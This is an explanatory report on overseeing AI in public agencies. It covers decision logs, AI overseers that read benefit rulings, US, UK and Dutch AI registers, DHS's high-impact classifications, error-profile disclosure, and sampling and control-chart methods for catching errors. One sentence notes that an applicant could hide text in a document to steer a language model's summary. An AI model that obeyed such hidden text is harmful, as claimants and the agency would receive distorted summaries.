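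A benefits agency could insist on similar terms before it signs a contract, when it has the most bargaining power. Caputo adds that courts can protect genuine trade secrets by letting only the judge and the challenger's experts see the material. Caputo also argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't make decisions about people's rights.

The agency may not want a good log either. Reed and colleagues point out that monitoring gives a regulator documented evidence that an organisation knew about a problem, whereas without it the regulator has to argue that the organisation should have known. Other regulators can use the same evidence. A cautious legal department might therefore advise recording as little as possible. The *Bridges* ruling on face recognition weakens the case for that advice in Britain, at least for discrimination, because not knowing about possible bias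 was no defence.

### Who can read millions of entries

Some log analysis doesn't require AI. If the entries have consistent fields, a simple database query can list every refusal that a referee signed without opening the transcript, and show whether the number of these refusals jumped after a new version arrived. This is a good reason to pay for a well-structured log before buying software to interpret it.

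Other questions require someone to understand the text, such as whether a draft fairly reflects an hour of testimony. Reed and colleagues argue that supervisors of autonomous AI will need access to logs while a system is running, and that only automation makes this possible. They report that the Mills Review, carried out for the FCA, recommended that the regulator develop its own AI agents for supervision. Such a system could compare many organisations at once. If several of them use the same model, an update may harm a few customers of each, too few for any single organisation to notice the pattern.

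Caputo argues that an AI tool could let legislators, who have small staffs and hundreds of subjects to cover, question the records behind a new regulation in ordinary language. They could ask, for example, which assumptions produced a cost estimate and what would happen if those assumptions changed. For benefit claims and other mass decisions, which often nobody would otherwise read, Caputo suggests that an overseer AI could read every case, look for inconsistencies and pass the doubtful ones to people.

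A worked example shows the attraction. Suppose 1% of 100,000 rulings leave out important testimony. An overseer AI catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. It sends 2,780 rulings to human analysts, of which 800 are faulty. At ten minutes each, the analysts need about 460 hours, compared with 16,700 hours to read everything. (The rates are invented, and a tool that flagged 20% of sound rulings would save far less.)

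The example also leaves 200 faulty rulings that nobody looks at. That might be tolerable if they were scattered at random, but the overseer may be built on the same model as the drafting tool, or on one trained on similar data, and may then overlook the same testimony for the same reason. The missed rulings would then be concentrated among people in similar situations, such as those who depend on buses. Caputo raises a related concern that an agency's internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review, and accepts that AI overseers could introduce their own errors and biases.

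Using a different supplier's model should help, though it can't guarantee independence. Checking a random sample of 500 rulings that the overseer passed would be a weak test, because the sample would contain only about one of the 200. Planting rulings with known omissions, including some about transport, would test the overseer much more efficiently.

As Caputo acknowledges, legislators also rely on records that agencies mostly control. If log entries don't record whether anyone opened a transcript, an AI system can't establish it, however many entries it reads. An agency that ran the system itself could also tune it to stress benefits and play down costs. Caputo proposes that bodies that already work for Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office, build and maintain the tools for legislators. That would keep agencies from tuning the tools, but the office would still need the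 power to obtain records that an agency had left out.

Finally, some supervisors prefer not to look for problems. Caputo concedes that legislators may find oversight politically damaging, or may like being able to blame an agency for unpopular results, and that AI can't compel them to act. Robodebt continued for years after government lawyers had identified the legal problem. A log that also recorded when each warning reached a supervisor might help, because a minister couldn't then plead ignorance, but a minister who foresaw this would have a reason not to ask for the warnings.

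## Reports and public registers: what agencies disclose

Agencies usually keep their logs internal. Outsiders learn about an agency's AI systems from what it publishes, such as a performance report or an entry in a public register, which lists AI systems with some facts about each. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that different audiences need different information, so it is a mistake to think of a system as either disclosed or secret.

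### Four audiences

| Audience | Information they can use | What they can do with it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Whether AI was involved, what evidence it had, what it wrote | Correct mistakes, appeal, become eligible | Some may pretend to be eligible |
| The public, including journalists and researchers | Which systems exist, error rates, results for each group | Compare agencies, press for changes | Fraudsters and competitors can read it too |
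| Regulators, auditors and courts | Logs, test data, code, the factors a system weighs | Check the agency's account, order changes | They may be too close to the agency |
| Competing suppliers | How the system works | Build a better or cheaper one | They may copy it without sharing the cost |

The Nevada worker who quit over the last bus would gain most from seeing the draft ruling, because she would notice that it didn't mention the bus. The tool's search settings would be no use to her, but a regulator's engineers might need them to find out why the tool misses appeals about transport. A journalist would learn more from each county's refusal rate than from a single draft.

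Cofone and Strandburg consider public disclosure the best option. They would limit disclosure to a narrower audience mainly when publication would help people cheat or let competitors copy a supplier's work.

### The American inventory

US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The list includes planned, trial and retired uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of the uses whose status agencies disclosed were still on trial or in development.

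It is hard to tell how fast the government's use of AI is growing. GovExec reports a 105% rise from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings reports 69%, which fits the 2024 total of about 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026). The lower total may be an earlier count. NASA's listed uses alone rose from 18 to 425, more than a quarter of the government-wide increase from the higher total. NASA told FedScoop that it had not greatly changed its use of AI but had started listing research projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, 2026).

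OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to describe each system's purpose, expected benefits and outputs. If a system is in full use and the agency rates it high-impact, the agency must also answer nine questions about risk. These cover testing, an impact assessment, possible harms, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals and consultation.

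Seven of the nine questions are multiple choice, and none is about error rates, override rates or the number of complaints. An agency whose tool wrongly refused one claim in five could truthfully answer that it had tested the tool and that claimants could appeal.

Many agencies didn't answer all the questions. Brookings found that agencies omitted some of the required risk information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in full use. More than half of all entries gave no details of who had developed the system. According to FedScoop, OMB did not at first publish its guidance, though it had in earlier years, so outsiders could not easily tell which gaps broke the rules.

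Some systems have no entry of their own. To save work, OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively, including drafting documents and summarising online interviews. High-impact systems still need separate entries. But if an agency used a commercial product to summarise benefit interviews and decided that this wasn't high-impact, the public might learn only that AI is used to summarise interviews somewhere in the agency.

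The inventory also excludes the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic research. Other agencies may withhold an entry from the public if the law allows it, but OMB forbids withholding entries to hide errors or avoid embarrassment. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the Department of Justice has acknowledged its inventory is incomplete because it withheld some information. Only someone with access to the withheld entries could check whether there were good reasons to withhold them.

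The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found most of the agencies' early AI inventories incomplete or inaccurate, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Reporting has improved since then, but a former White House adviser told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had explained its safeguards in more detail in 2024 than in 2025.

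### The British and Dutch registers

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly. It has fields for human review, appeals and the model's performance, so a supervisor could learn more from a complete record than from a complete American entry. But departments have been slow to publish records. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 in January 2025, almost a year after the government announced that departments would have to use the standard.

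In the Netherlands, the Court of Audit tested the public algorithm register by asking central government organisations which AI systems they used or were developing. In October 2024 it reported 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the register. Both countries' registers have grown since these counts. The Dutch method is still a good way to audit a register because it can reveal missing systems, but it depends on organisations telling the auditor more than they tell the public.

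### Homeland Security's classifications

American agencies decide for themselves which of their AI systems are high-impact, and therefore how much they must disclose about them. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) tells each agency's chief AI officer to set up a process for making these decisions. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including many in law enforcement, but an agency can decide that a particular system doesn't meet the definition. *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, guidance from OPM, the government's personnel office, explains that an official then notifies the agency's own chief AI officer in writing.

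In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control and immigration enforcement, decided that 46 of its 205 active AI systems were not high-impact after presuming they were, according to FedScoop. The government-wide inventory contains 110 such systems, so DHS probably accounts for about two-fifths of them. DHS rated another 51 of its systems high-impact.

One of the 46 is ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir. It uses language models to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, and immigration officers use the results as leads for enforcement. DHS argues in its *AI Use Case Inventory* that the tool only extracts and tidies addresses, that officers check its output, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. DHS concludes that the output does not meet OMB's test of being "a principal basis" for decisions with significant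 effects.

The point about addresses is somewhat persuasive. If copying an address from a warrant made a system high-impact, a document scanner might qualify, and staff assessing scanners' risks would have less time to assess face recognition. The point about human review is weaker, because a system can be high-impact under OMB's memorandum even if a human oversees it. OMB also wrote "a" rather than "the" principal basis, so a decision can have several.

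In the opinion piece *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls DHS's reasoning a fallacy. Froude argues that an AI system has already selected what to flag and what to leave out by the time an officer sees the output, and that the officer cannot then unsee it. For example, DHS's surveillance towers alert border agents when they detect what is probably a person. DHS says the system "merely alerts" agents. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

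The claim that people can't judge independently once they have seen an AI system's output is too strong. The Wisconsin bail judge usually made the same decision with or without the algorithm's assessment. But the tower example is persuasive because the system selects which cases agents review. An agent can dismiss a false alert but can't review anything the tower failed to flag. Froude also overstates how many systems escape the rules. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection, both part of DHS, rate their face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, as high-impact.

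ICE and Customs and Border Protection apply the definition of "high-impact" differently. According to Brookings, ICE decided that systems were not high-impact if their output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection rated such systems high-impact while noting that staff did not act on the output alone. Just Security reported that DHS had also relied on the human review argument under the previous rules, which used the category "rights-impacting."

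Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision-making process than whether it is a principal basis for the decision. A test based on whether AI is part of the process might help because it would leave less room for argument, but it would also cover more harmless tools.

An agency's classification of a system strongly affects what supervisors learn about it. Because ICE rated Mobile Fortify high-impact, the January inventory showed that ICE had not finished an impact assessment, set up a fail-safe or created a way to appeal, although agents had used the app since May 2025. ELITE was not rated high-impact, so its entry gives its purpose, supplier, start date and DHS's reasons for the classification, but none of the nine answers about risk. An agency can therefore attract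 more criticism by rating a system high-impact than by deciding that it isn't.

DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, three months after the deadline to bring high-impact systems into line with OMB's rules or switch them off. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that the department had filled in most of the missing answers about risk. But Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an app for identifying travellers, without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier answers. ICE had moved a licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to the trial stage, where the rules are looser. ICE also deleted its earlier answers about the reader, in which it had said only that the work was in progress.

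The update did make some entries more informative. The department upgraded an airport screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards. It also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet in use. FedScoop found these changes by comparing the two versions. Such comparisons would be much easier if registers kept every old version and gave the date and reason for each change.

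### Two systems with the same error rate

Cofone and Strandburg argue that how much an agency must disclose should depend on the system's errors, not on how much an official relied on it. They treat everyone who designs, buys or uses a decision-making system as an agent of the public. Such an agent may work hardest to prevent the errors that others would notice and blame it for, and secrecy can hide the errors it neglects. For example, a police department will complain to its supplier about crimes the software failed to predict, but the people the software wrongly flags have no say.

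Their test works roughly as follows:

1. The agency publishes the system's error profile, how it estimated the profile, and how decisions differ between groups.
2. If both wrongful refusals and wrongful grants are rare in every group, the agency is probably serving the public well. Concerns such as trade secrets can then decide how much more it discloses.
3. If both are common, the agency should normally disclose a great deal, because a system that makes so many mistakes has little worth protecting.
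4. If the error rate is moderate but the errors fall mostly on one side, or differ between groups, the agency must justify the pattern. Without a good justification, it has to disclose more.

Suppose that two systems each decide 10,000 benefit claims, and that half of the claimants are entitled to the money. One claimant in ten needs an interpreter, and half of those are entitled too. (The numbers are invented.)

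| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong decisions | 800 (8%) | 800 (8%) |
| Wrongful refusals, out of 5,000 entitled claimants | 400 (8%) | 720 (14.4%) |
| Wrongful grants, out of 5,000 claimants who weren't entitled | 400 (8%) | 80 (1.6%) |
| Wrongful refusals among 500 entitled claimants with an interpreter | 40 (8%) | 200 (40%) |
| Wrongful refusals among the other 4,500 entitled claimants | 360 (8%) | 520 (11.6%) |

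A supervisor who saw only the overall rate would think the two systems were equally good. Under the test, System B's agency has to explain why it refuses nine entitled people for every person it wrongly pays, and why it refuses two in five entitled claimants who need an interpreter. Perhaps it had little data on interpreted interviews, and better data would be expensive. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this can be a real reason, but argue that the public should decide whether better data is worth the expense, because the agency has an interest in keeping its costs down.

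System A may also need explaining. Cofone and Strandburg think it is almost certainly worse to deny food aid to a family that needs it than to give it to one that doesn't, so a good benefits system with a moderate error rate should wrongly grant aid more often than it wrongly refuses it. They also recommend checking even balanced systems when most of the people affected have little political influence, as is the case with benefits.

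The same figures could support the opposite conclusion for another kind of decision. Suppose a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrongful grant. System A would cause 4,400 units of harm and System B 7,280. If the systems instead decided applications for gun licences, and a wrongful grant did ten times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, System A would still cause 4,400 units but System B only 1,520. A supervisor can therefore use an error profile to decide what to ask about, but she also needs to know how much harm each kind of error does.

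The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, involved a similar pattern. Cofone and Strandburg explain that the tool's overall error rates were similar for Black and white defendants. But it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

### When nobody knows the error profile

The test is difficult to apply mainly because agencies often don't know which decisions were wrong. Cofone and Strandburg reply that an agency's inability to produce an error profile is a warning sign, and that policymakers might ban a system until one exists. Requiring a profile would also make agencies collect the missing information. In the meantime, an agency can publish how often it refuses each group, since it can count refusals without knowing which were wrong.

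This is a good response to an agency that has never looked for errors, but it works less well if the agency's data miss most wrongful refusals, as they often do. If every wrongful grant came to light but only a tenth of the wrongful refusals did, System A would appear to have made 440 errors and System B only 152, even though System B did more harm to claimants.

Cofone and Strandburg suggest that developers can estimate a profile from the data they used to train or test a model. But if those data are past decisions, the profile measures how well the model matches past practice, which may have been unlawful, as it was in Australia's penalty system. They also suggest reviewing a set of cases more intensively, which is much safer if the agency chooses the cases at random and includes refusals.

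Refusal rates for each group can also mislead, because groups may differ in what share of their members are entitled, so the presumption has to be rebuttable. Cofone and Strandburg also let each field decide how large a difference must be to matter.

### The case for secrecy

Agencies worry that applicants will use published information to cheat. Suppose a fraud model flags claims when several people use the same bank account. Publishing this rule would make the model less effective and less fair, because fraudsters would open separate accounts and the model would mostly flag honest relatives who share one.

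Cofone and Strandburg accept that such cases exist but set four conditions for them. The system must rely on an imperfect sign of eligibility, people must be able to change that sign, changing it must be worth the effort or expense, and the change must not make them more eligible. The bank-account rule meets all four, but a rule based on age doesn't, because nobody can change their age.

Accurate systems are usually hard to cheat. If a charity selects job applicants who have volunteered for ten hours, anyone might do that for show, but hardly anyone would volunteer ten hours a week for five years just to get a job. There are exceptions. Visiting a gang's hideout may be excellent evidence of membership until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves elsewhere.

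People can also use information to correct mistakes. System B wrongly refuses 720 people, and many of them could win their claims if they knew what it got wrong. An agency that worries only about cheating ignores this benefit. Its worry is also less convincing if the agency has done little about the many wrongful grants its system already makes.

Suppliers, by contrast, worry about competitors. A small company may spend years building an accurate tool, and if rivals could read the design, nobody might fund the next one. Agencies would then have worse tools to choose from, and claimants would get worse decisions. Cofone and Strandburg think this argument is strongest for accurate products that a company sells to many customers. It is much weaker for a system custom-built for an agency, because the contract paid for development, and it hardly applies to software that an agency wrote itself.

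Security is a further reason for secrecy. If applicants knew which language model reads their documents and what instructions it follows, one of them could hide text in a document to steer the model's summary. Police also have good reason not to publish the limits of their surveillance equipment. But these are reasons to withhold particular details, not to hide that the system exists. In its guidance, OMB tells agencies to leave out only the details they can't publish.

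Cofone and Strandburg argue that publishing an error profile creates no legitimate concern about cheating or trade secrets. They are right about trade secrets, since System B's profile wouldn't help a competitor copy it. But publishing that a tool misses 60% of forged payslips might encourage forgery. The agency could publish the overall rate of wrongful grants and give the breakdown by type of fraud only to an auditor.

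System B's agency could disclose other details in stages. After publishing its profile, it would first have to explain the refusals among people with interpreters. If the explanation were poor, an independent auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the training data and the factors the model uses. In a lawsuit, a judge could allow only the claimant's lawyers and experts to see this material. The auditor's or the court's findings could then justify wider publication.

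Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that whoever sees the confidential material may have interests of their own. An auditor may depend on the agency for its next contract, and a government regulator may be reluctant to embarrass another part of the government. Cofone and Strandburg suggest paying attention to how auditors are funded, and perhaps giving representatives of affected groups a legal duty of loyalty to those groups. Another difficulty is that few people understand both benefits law and machine learning.

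Limiting disclosure to experts works poorly for information about a person's own case, because that person can check it better than any auditor. An agency can show an asylum seeker the summary of her interview without revealing how the software works.

### Seeing the records or hearing an explanation

An agency can also publish a great deal without letting anyone check it. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) distinguish disclosure, which lets outsiders see original documents or data, from communication, in which an organisation explains material it keeps hidden. They argued that the draft AI Act largely replaced disclosure with communication. The organisation under scrutiny would then decide what to include and how to present it, and outsiders could not check its account.

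Busuioc and colleagues admit that original records are harder to read. But such records leave officials less opportunity to change the account, and journalists, lawyers and researchers can help the public interpret them. Busuioc and colleagues don't claim that disclosure is enough. Busuioc had earlier described accountability as requiring information, an explanation and the possibility of consequences, so a supervisor needs both the agency's explanation and the means to test it.

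The final AI Act addresses part of the criticism by letting regulators demand the underlying records instead of relying on a supplier's description. The public gained less, because suppliers and agencies write the entries in the EU database, and the right to an explanation gives a claimant only the agency's own account of what happened.

The same criticism applies to the American inventory. DHS states that officers check the addresses ELITE extracts, but the entry doesn't show how often they check or how many mistakes they find. Full disclosure isn't always possible, though, because nobody should publish asylum interviews or criminal records.

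An agency can often let others check its account without publishing the original records. It could publish its figures and the method behind them, and let an independent auditor repeat the work on the confidential files. The Home Office, for example, could publish the marking form for its asylum summaries and report how many of the summaries that failed had left out evidence of persecution, without releasing any interview text.

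## Triggers for review: complaints, thresholds and random samples

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts a review, so nobody has to decide during a backlog whether a figure looks bad enough to need one. Otherwise, an agency can publish its error rate every quarter and nobody may act on it. The trigger might be a complaint, a low confidence score, a bad result in a random sample, or an event such as a new version of the model.

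### The case for waiting for complaints

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argues that the US Congress sensibly relied on complaints to supervise agencies. Critics had argued that Congress was neglecting this duty because it seldom inspected the agencies. The paper compares active inspection to a police patrol, in which Congress examines a sample of an agency's actions and looks for violations. It compares complaint-driven oversight to a fire alarm, in which Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to examine decisions, accuse an agency and seek a remedy, and responds when somebody raises the alarm.

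Patrols are expensive, and most of what they examine is unobjectionable. They can also miss the violations that matter. With fire alarms, the people who complain bear much of the cost of finding a problem, and they point to a particular decision. Laws are often vague, so legislators may not know what they object to until someone describes the harm.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes a case from 2014 in which journalists and an inspector general reported long waits at some veterans' hospitals and the deaths of patients on waiting lists. Congress investigated and passed a law in response.

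It is harder to complain about an AI-assisted decision than about a months-long wait for an appointment, because the person affected must know about the decision, recognise the error and be able to complain. The Nevada worker knows that she lost her appeal. She may notice that the ruling doesn't mention the bus, but assume that the bus is legally irrelevant. If she suspects a mistake, she still has to challenge it while looking for another job. People who wrongly receive a benefit have little reason to complain.

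### When the number of complaints misleads

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and 5,000 are wrong. If 2% of the people affected by an error complain, the agency receives 100 complaints. The next year, a new version of its AI tool doubles the errors to 10,000. The new version also writes vaguer letters, so people are half as likely to recognise a mistake and complain, and the agency again receives 100 complaints.

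| | Wrong decisions | Share of those affected who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |
| Worse tool, vaguer letters | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Better tool, clearer letters | 4,000 | 4% | 160 |

The last row shows the opposite mistake. A supervisor who judged agencies by their complaints would penalise this one for explaining its decisions properly.

Appeals have the same weakness. Nick Ortiz Law, a firm that represents claimants, has published official figures on US disability claims for the 2025 fiscal year. Officials made 2,246,542 initial decisions and approved 36%, which leaves about 1.4 million refusals. Judges held 277,740 hearings and approved 50% of those claims. People with strong cases may be more likely to persist, and judges may see new evidence or a claimant whose health has worsened, so the 50% approval rate does not mean that half of all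 refusals are mistakes. The hearings also don't show how many of the people who gave up would have won (the selective labels problem again).

Complaints are more useful as leads. If 12 of 100 complaints mention buses, a supervisor can check other transport cases, including those of people who never complained.

### Confidence scores and confident errors

An agency could instead use the system to select cases for review. Some tools give each output a confidence score, an estimate of how likely it is to be right, and the agency can send every output below a set score to an expert.

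Checking only the lowest-scoring drafts can save experts a lot of work. Suppose a tool produces 10,000 drafts, of which 500 are wrong. The 1,000 drafts with the lowest scores contain 300 of the errors, and the other 9,000 contain 200. Experts who check the low-scoring drafts can find 60% of the errors by reading 10% of the drafts. If they picked 1,000 drafts at random, they would find about 50 errors.

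But nobody checks the high-scoring drafts, which contain 200 errors. If that number rose to 400 the next month, the results from the low-scoring drafts might not change.

Confident errors are especially likely when the system doesn't detect missing information. Without the testimony about the bus, the worker's appeal looks easy to refuse. A tool that relies on an old law can also give a high confidence score to an answer based on the wrong rule. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, nine out of ten outputs with a score of 90% are right. An agency can establish this only by checking some high-scoring outputs.

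The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends a formal way to resolve cases where a reviewer disagrees with a high-confidence output, if necessary by taking them to senior management. That would help a junior official who thinks the system is wrong, but it would not help find errors that no official has noticed.

Risk scores, which predict fraudulent claims or wrong decisions, have the same blind spot. They can also influence the reviewer. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) warns that fraud examiners may rely too heavily on an AI system's risk score. An agency could hide the scores from examiners and mix some randomly chosen cases in with the flagged ones.

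### How many cases to check

A random sample can include a decision even if nobody complained about it and the system's confidence was high. The right sample size depends on what the supervisor wants to know.

A supervisor can use a small random sample to check whether errors are fairly rare. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So if experts check 299 randomly chosen cases and find no errors, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, though it may not be zero.

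Measuring an error rate takes many more cases. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, she needs

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825 cases

The number of cases an agency must check to estimate its overall error rate depends little on how many decisions it makes. An agency that makes 10 million decisions needs about 1,825 cases, and one that makes 10,000 needs about 1,540. A fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule. The EDPS suggests checking a defined share of decision logs and gives 10% as an example. At that share, an agency with 100,000 decisions would check 10,000, far more than it needs to estimate the overall rate. A small programme with 400 decisions would check 40, and even if 5% of its decisions were wrong, the sample would contain no errors about 12% of the time.

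By this standard, the Home Office's check of 203 asylum summaries, 45 of which failed, was reasonably informative. If the department chose the summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between about 17% and 28%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but this one is enough to show that the department has a problem.

These calculations assume that the experts recognise every error in the cases they review. If they catch only 80% of errors, a measured error rate of 5% means a true rate of about 6.25%.

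### Refusals and small groups

A simple random sample contains mostly common cases. Suppose 20% of an agency's decisions are refusals, and 15% of the refusals and 2.5% of the grants are wrong. The overall error rate is then 5%. If the agency can check 1,000 cases, it could check 200 refusals and 800 grants, in proportion to their numbers, or 500 of each.

| | 200 refusals and 800 grants | 500 refusals and 500 grants |
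|---|---|---|
| Margin of error for refusals | ±4.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| Margin of error for grants | ±1.1 points | ±1.4 points |
| Margin of error for the overall rate | ±1.3 points | ±1.3 points |
| Expected share of the sample that is wrong | 5% | 8.75% |

Checking more refusals gives a much better estimate of wrongful refusals and makes the other estimates only slightly worse. But the agency can't report the sample's 8.75% as its overall error rate. It has to weight the results by how common each kind of decision is, which gives 5% (20% of 15%, plus 80% of 2.5%).

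Small groups also need to be sampled separately. If 2% of appeals involve transport, a random sample of 300 will include about six transport cases. Even if a tenth of all transport rulings were wrong, there would be a better than even chance that all six were correct. The agency would need 29 transport cases for a 95% chance of including at least one error, and a simple random sample would need about 1,450 appeals to include that many. The agency could review far fewer cases by drawing 29 directly from the transport appeals, provided that the log labels them.

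### Turning samples into an alarm

Monthly samples vary by chance, so an agency needs a way to tell whether a rise in errors reflects a problem with the tool. Factories have long used control charts for this. An inspector plots each month's errors and investigates when the number crosses a limit set in advance. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar idea for AI, in which software alerts overseers when an important measure moves outside its limits.

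Suppose experts check 300 random cases a month and usually find errors in 5% of them. The average is 15 errors, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of about 3.8. A conventional chart sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, so the alarm would go off at 27 errors. A limit of two standard deviations would lower that to 23.

| Alarm goes off at | Average time between false alarms | Chance of an alarm in the first month if the error rate rises to 7% | Chance if it rises to 10% |
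|---|---|---|---|
| 27 errors | 32 years | 11% | 75% |
| 23 errors | 3 years | 36% | 93% |

Either version would probably catch a doubling of errors within two months, even if the number of complaints stayed at 100. A rise to 7% is harder to detect. The agency could also use a chart that adds up small excesses from month to month, which would reveal a modest but lasting rise sooner.

The chart should have a lower limit too. Three or fewer errors would be very unusual at a true rate of 5%, so a count that low may mean that the tool has improved or that the experts have started approving whatever they see.

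### Disability claims in the United States

State agencies make most initial decisions on federal disability benefits, and the Social Security Administration checks their work. The Social Security Administration's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2025) describes several kinds of check:

- Quality assurance reviews measure each state agency's accuracy.
- Pre-effectuation reviews examine at least half of most kinds of approval before payment. A predictive model narrows the choice to approvals that are likely to be wrong.
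- Targeted denial reviews use a similar model to select refusals.

The law requires the checks on approvals, but the targeted checks on refusals are optional. According to notes for a presentation by the Social Security Administration (2025), the checks on refusals address a concern that the agency looks only for wrongful approvals. State agencies must correct the errors these checks find, but the errors don't count towards their accuracy rates. Excluding them is sensible because a sample of refusals chosen for looking wrong would make any state's decisions look inaccurate.

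Under the Social Security Administration's *Performance accuracy standard*, a case counts as an error if the file is missing a medical document it should have contained, even if the document would not have changed the result. If Nevada adopted this rule, a draft that left out important testimony would count as faulty even if the worker would have lost anyway. The federal target is 97% accuracy on this measure, which corresponds to 99% correct decisions, and the minimum is 90.6%.

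A state agency that falls below the minimum standard for accuracy can receive a formal notice, but only if it is also slow. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Action we will take* (2011), the federal agency sends this written notice when a state misses two of three minimum standards for at least two quarters in a row. One of the two must be accuracy, and the other standards concern processing times. An AI tool that clears the backlog could therefore prevent a notice while making decisions worse.

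The remaining steps are slow. The state agency first receives support, then has three months to adjust. The process continues only if the agency then misses the standards again for two consecutive quarters within a year, according to the rule as reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network. The state has 30 days to request a hearing before the federal government moves to take over the agency's work. All this takes at least 16 months from the first bad quarter, plus however long the support lasts. Replacing a whole state agency is drastic, so some delay is reasonable, but a faulty software update could affect many thousands of claims in that time.

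### Automated death benefits for veterans' families

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) completed a record 3 million claims in the 2025 fiscal year. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that a senior official credited AI-assisted tools with raising accuracy to 93.95%. MeriTalk later reported 94.02%. If VA estimated each rate by checking 10,000 issues, chance alone could move it by about half a percentage point, far more than the 0.07-point difference between them.

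The 93.95% also measures accuracy per issue, such as an individual medical condition, rather than per claim. If a claim covers five conditions and staff decide each one correctly 94% of the time, independently of the others, they would get the whole claim right only about 73% of the time.

VA's independent inspectors looked more closely at one fully automated programme. Its software extracts data from scanned documents and applies fixed rules to decide whether a veteran's survivors should receive death benefits. It can grant a claim without human involvement, and it sends claims it can't grant to staff. For the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), inspectors sampled 160 of the roughly 8,100 grants made in the year to August 2024. They selected 80 cases in which high blood pressure contributed to the death, because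 early tests had suggested more errors in such cases, and 80 others. A proportional sample would have included about 19 blood-pressure cases.

The evidence supported most of the grants, but all 160 decisions failed the requirements for listing evidence, and 145 letters left out findings in the claimant's favour, which later officials would normally have to respect. Nine cases led to wrong payments, which after weighting suggests an error rate of about 5% (90% confidence interval 1.5% to 8.8%). The inspectors cautiously reported an error rate of "at least 2 percent" and at least $2.7 million in wrong payments, although their central estimate of wrong payments was $6.7 million. Because the 2% is a minimum, a supervisor who quoted it as the error rate would probably understate the problem.

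VA's quality checks had missed the problems with the letters. Its checklist for automated claims tested whether the software had extracted the right data, followed its rules and correctly granted the benefit, but did not cover everything the law requires in a letter. VA replied that the longer checklist for staff is meant to catch human variation, which software doesn't have. That is a reason to test fewer letters, but the ones tested should still be checked against every legal requirement.

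VA also maintained that its automated decisions met all legal requirements and questioned how the inspectors had chosen their sample. Its quality staff had agreed with the inspectors about the errors.

In April 2020, a month before VA began introducing the automation, an analyst reported that decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The office responsible closed the report that month without changing anything, because it thought the decision and the letter together listed enough evidence. Five years later, the inspectors were still finding the same fault, and thousands of families had received letters that made errors harder to recognise.

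Congress could not easily have discovered this either. A 2022 law required VA to submit a plan explaining how it would follow certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The inspectors found that the plan did not disclose that VA already granted some death benefits without human involvement.

### Random tax audits beside targeted ones

Tax authorities also need both targeted and random checks. The US Internal Revenue Service chooses most audits because something about a return looks suspicious, but its National Research Program also audits a random sample of taxpayers. The agency uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve the formulas for choosing other audits.

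Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of targeted audits and 15% of random ones find unpaid tax. The 60% would show that the targeting works, not that most taxpayers underpay. Random audits also provide data for the targeting formula on kinds of people the authority didn't already suspect.

### Events that should start a review

Some changes make past samples a poor guide to future decisions. An agency should respond to such changes without waiting for the error rate to rise.

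| Event | What may have gone wrong | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Change in law | The tool still applies the old rule | Run test cases that the new law should decide differently |
| Update to the model, its instructions or its database | New errors have appeared | Run the same saved cases through the old and new versions |
| New group of claimants | The tool has seen few similar cases | Draw a separate sample from that group |
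| Sudden fall in overrides | Reviewers have stopped checking | Plant errors and sample the accepted recommendations |

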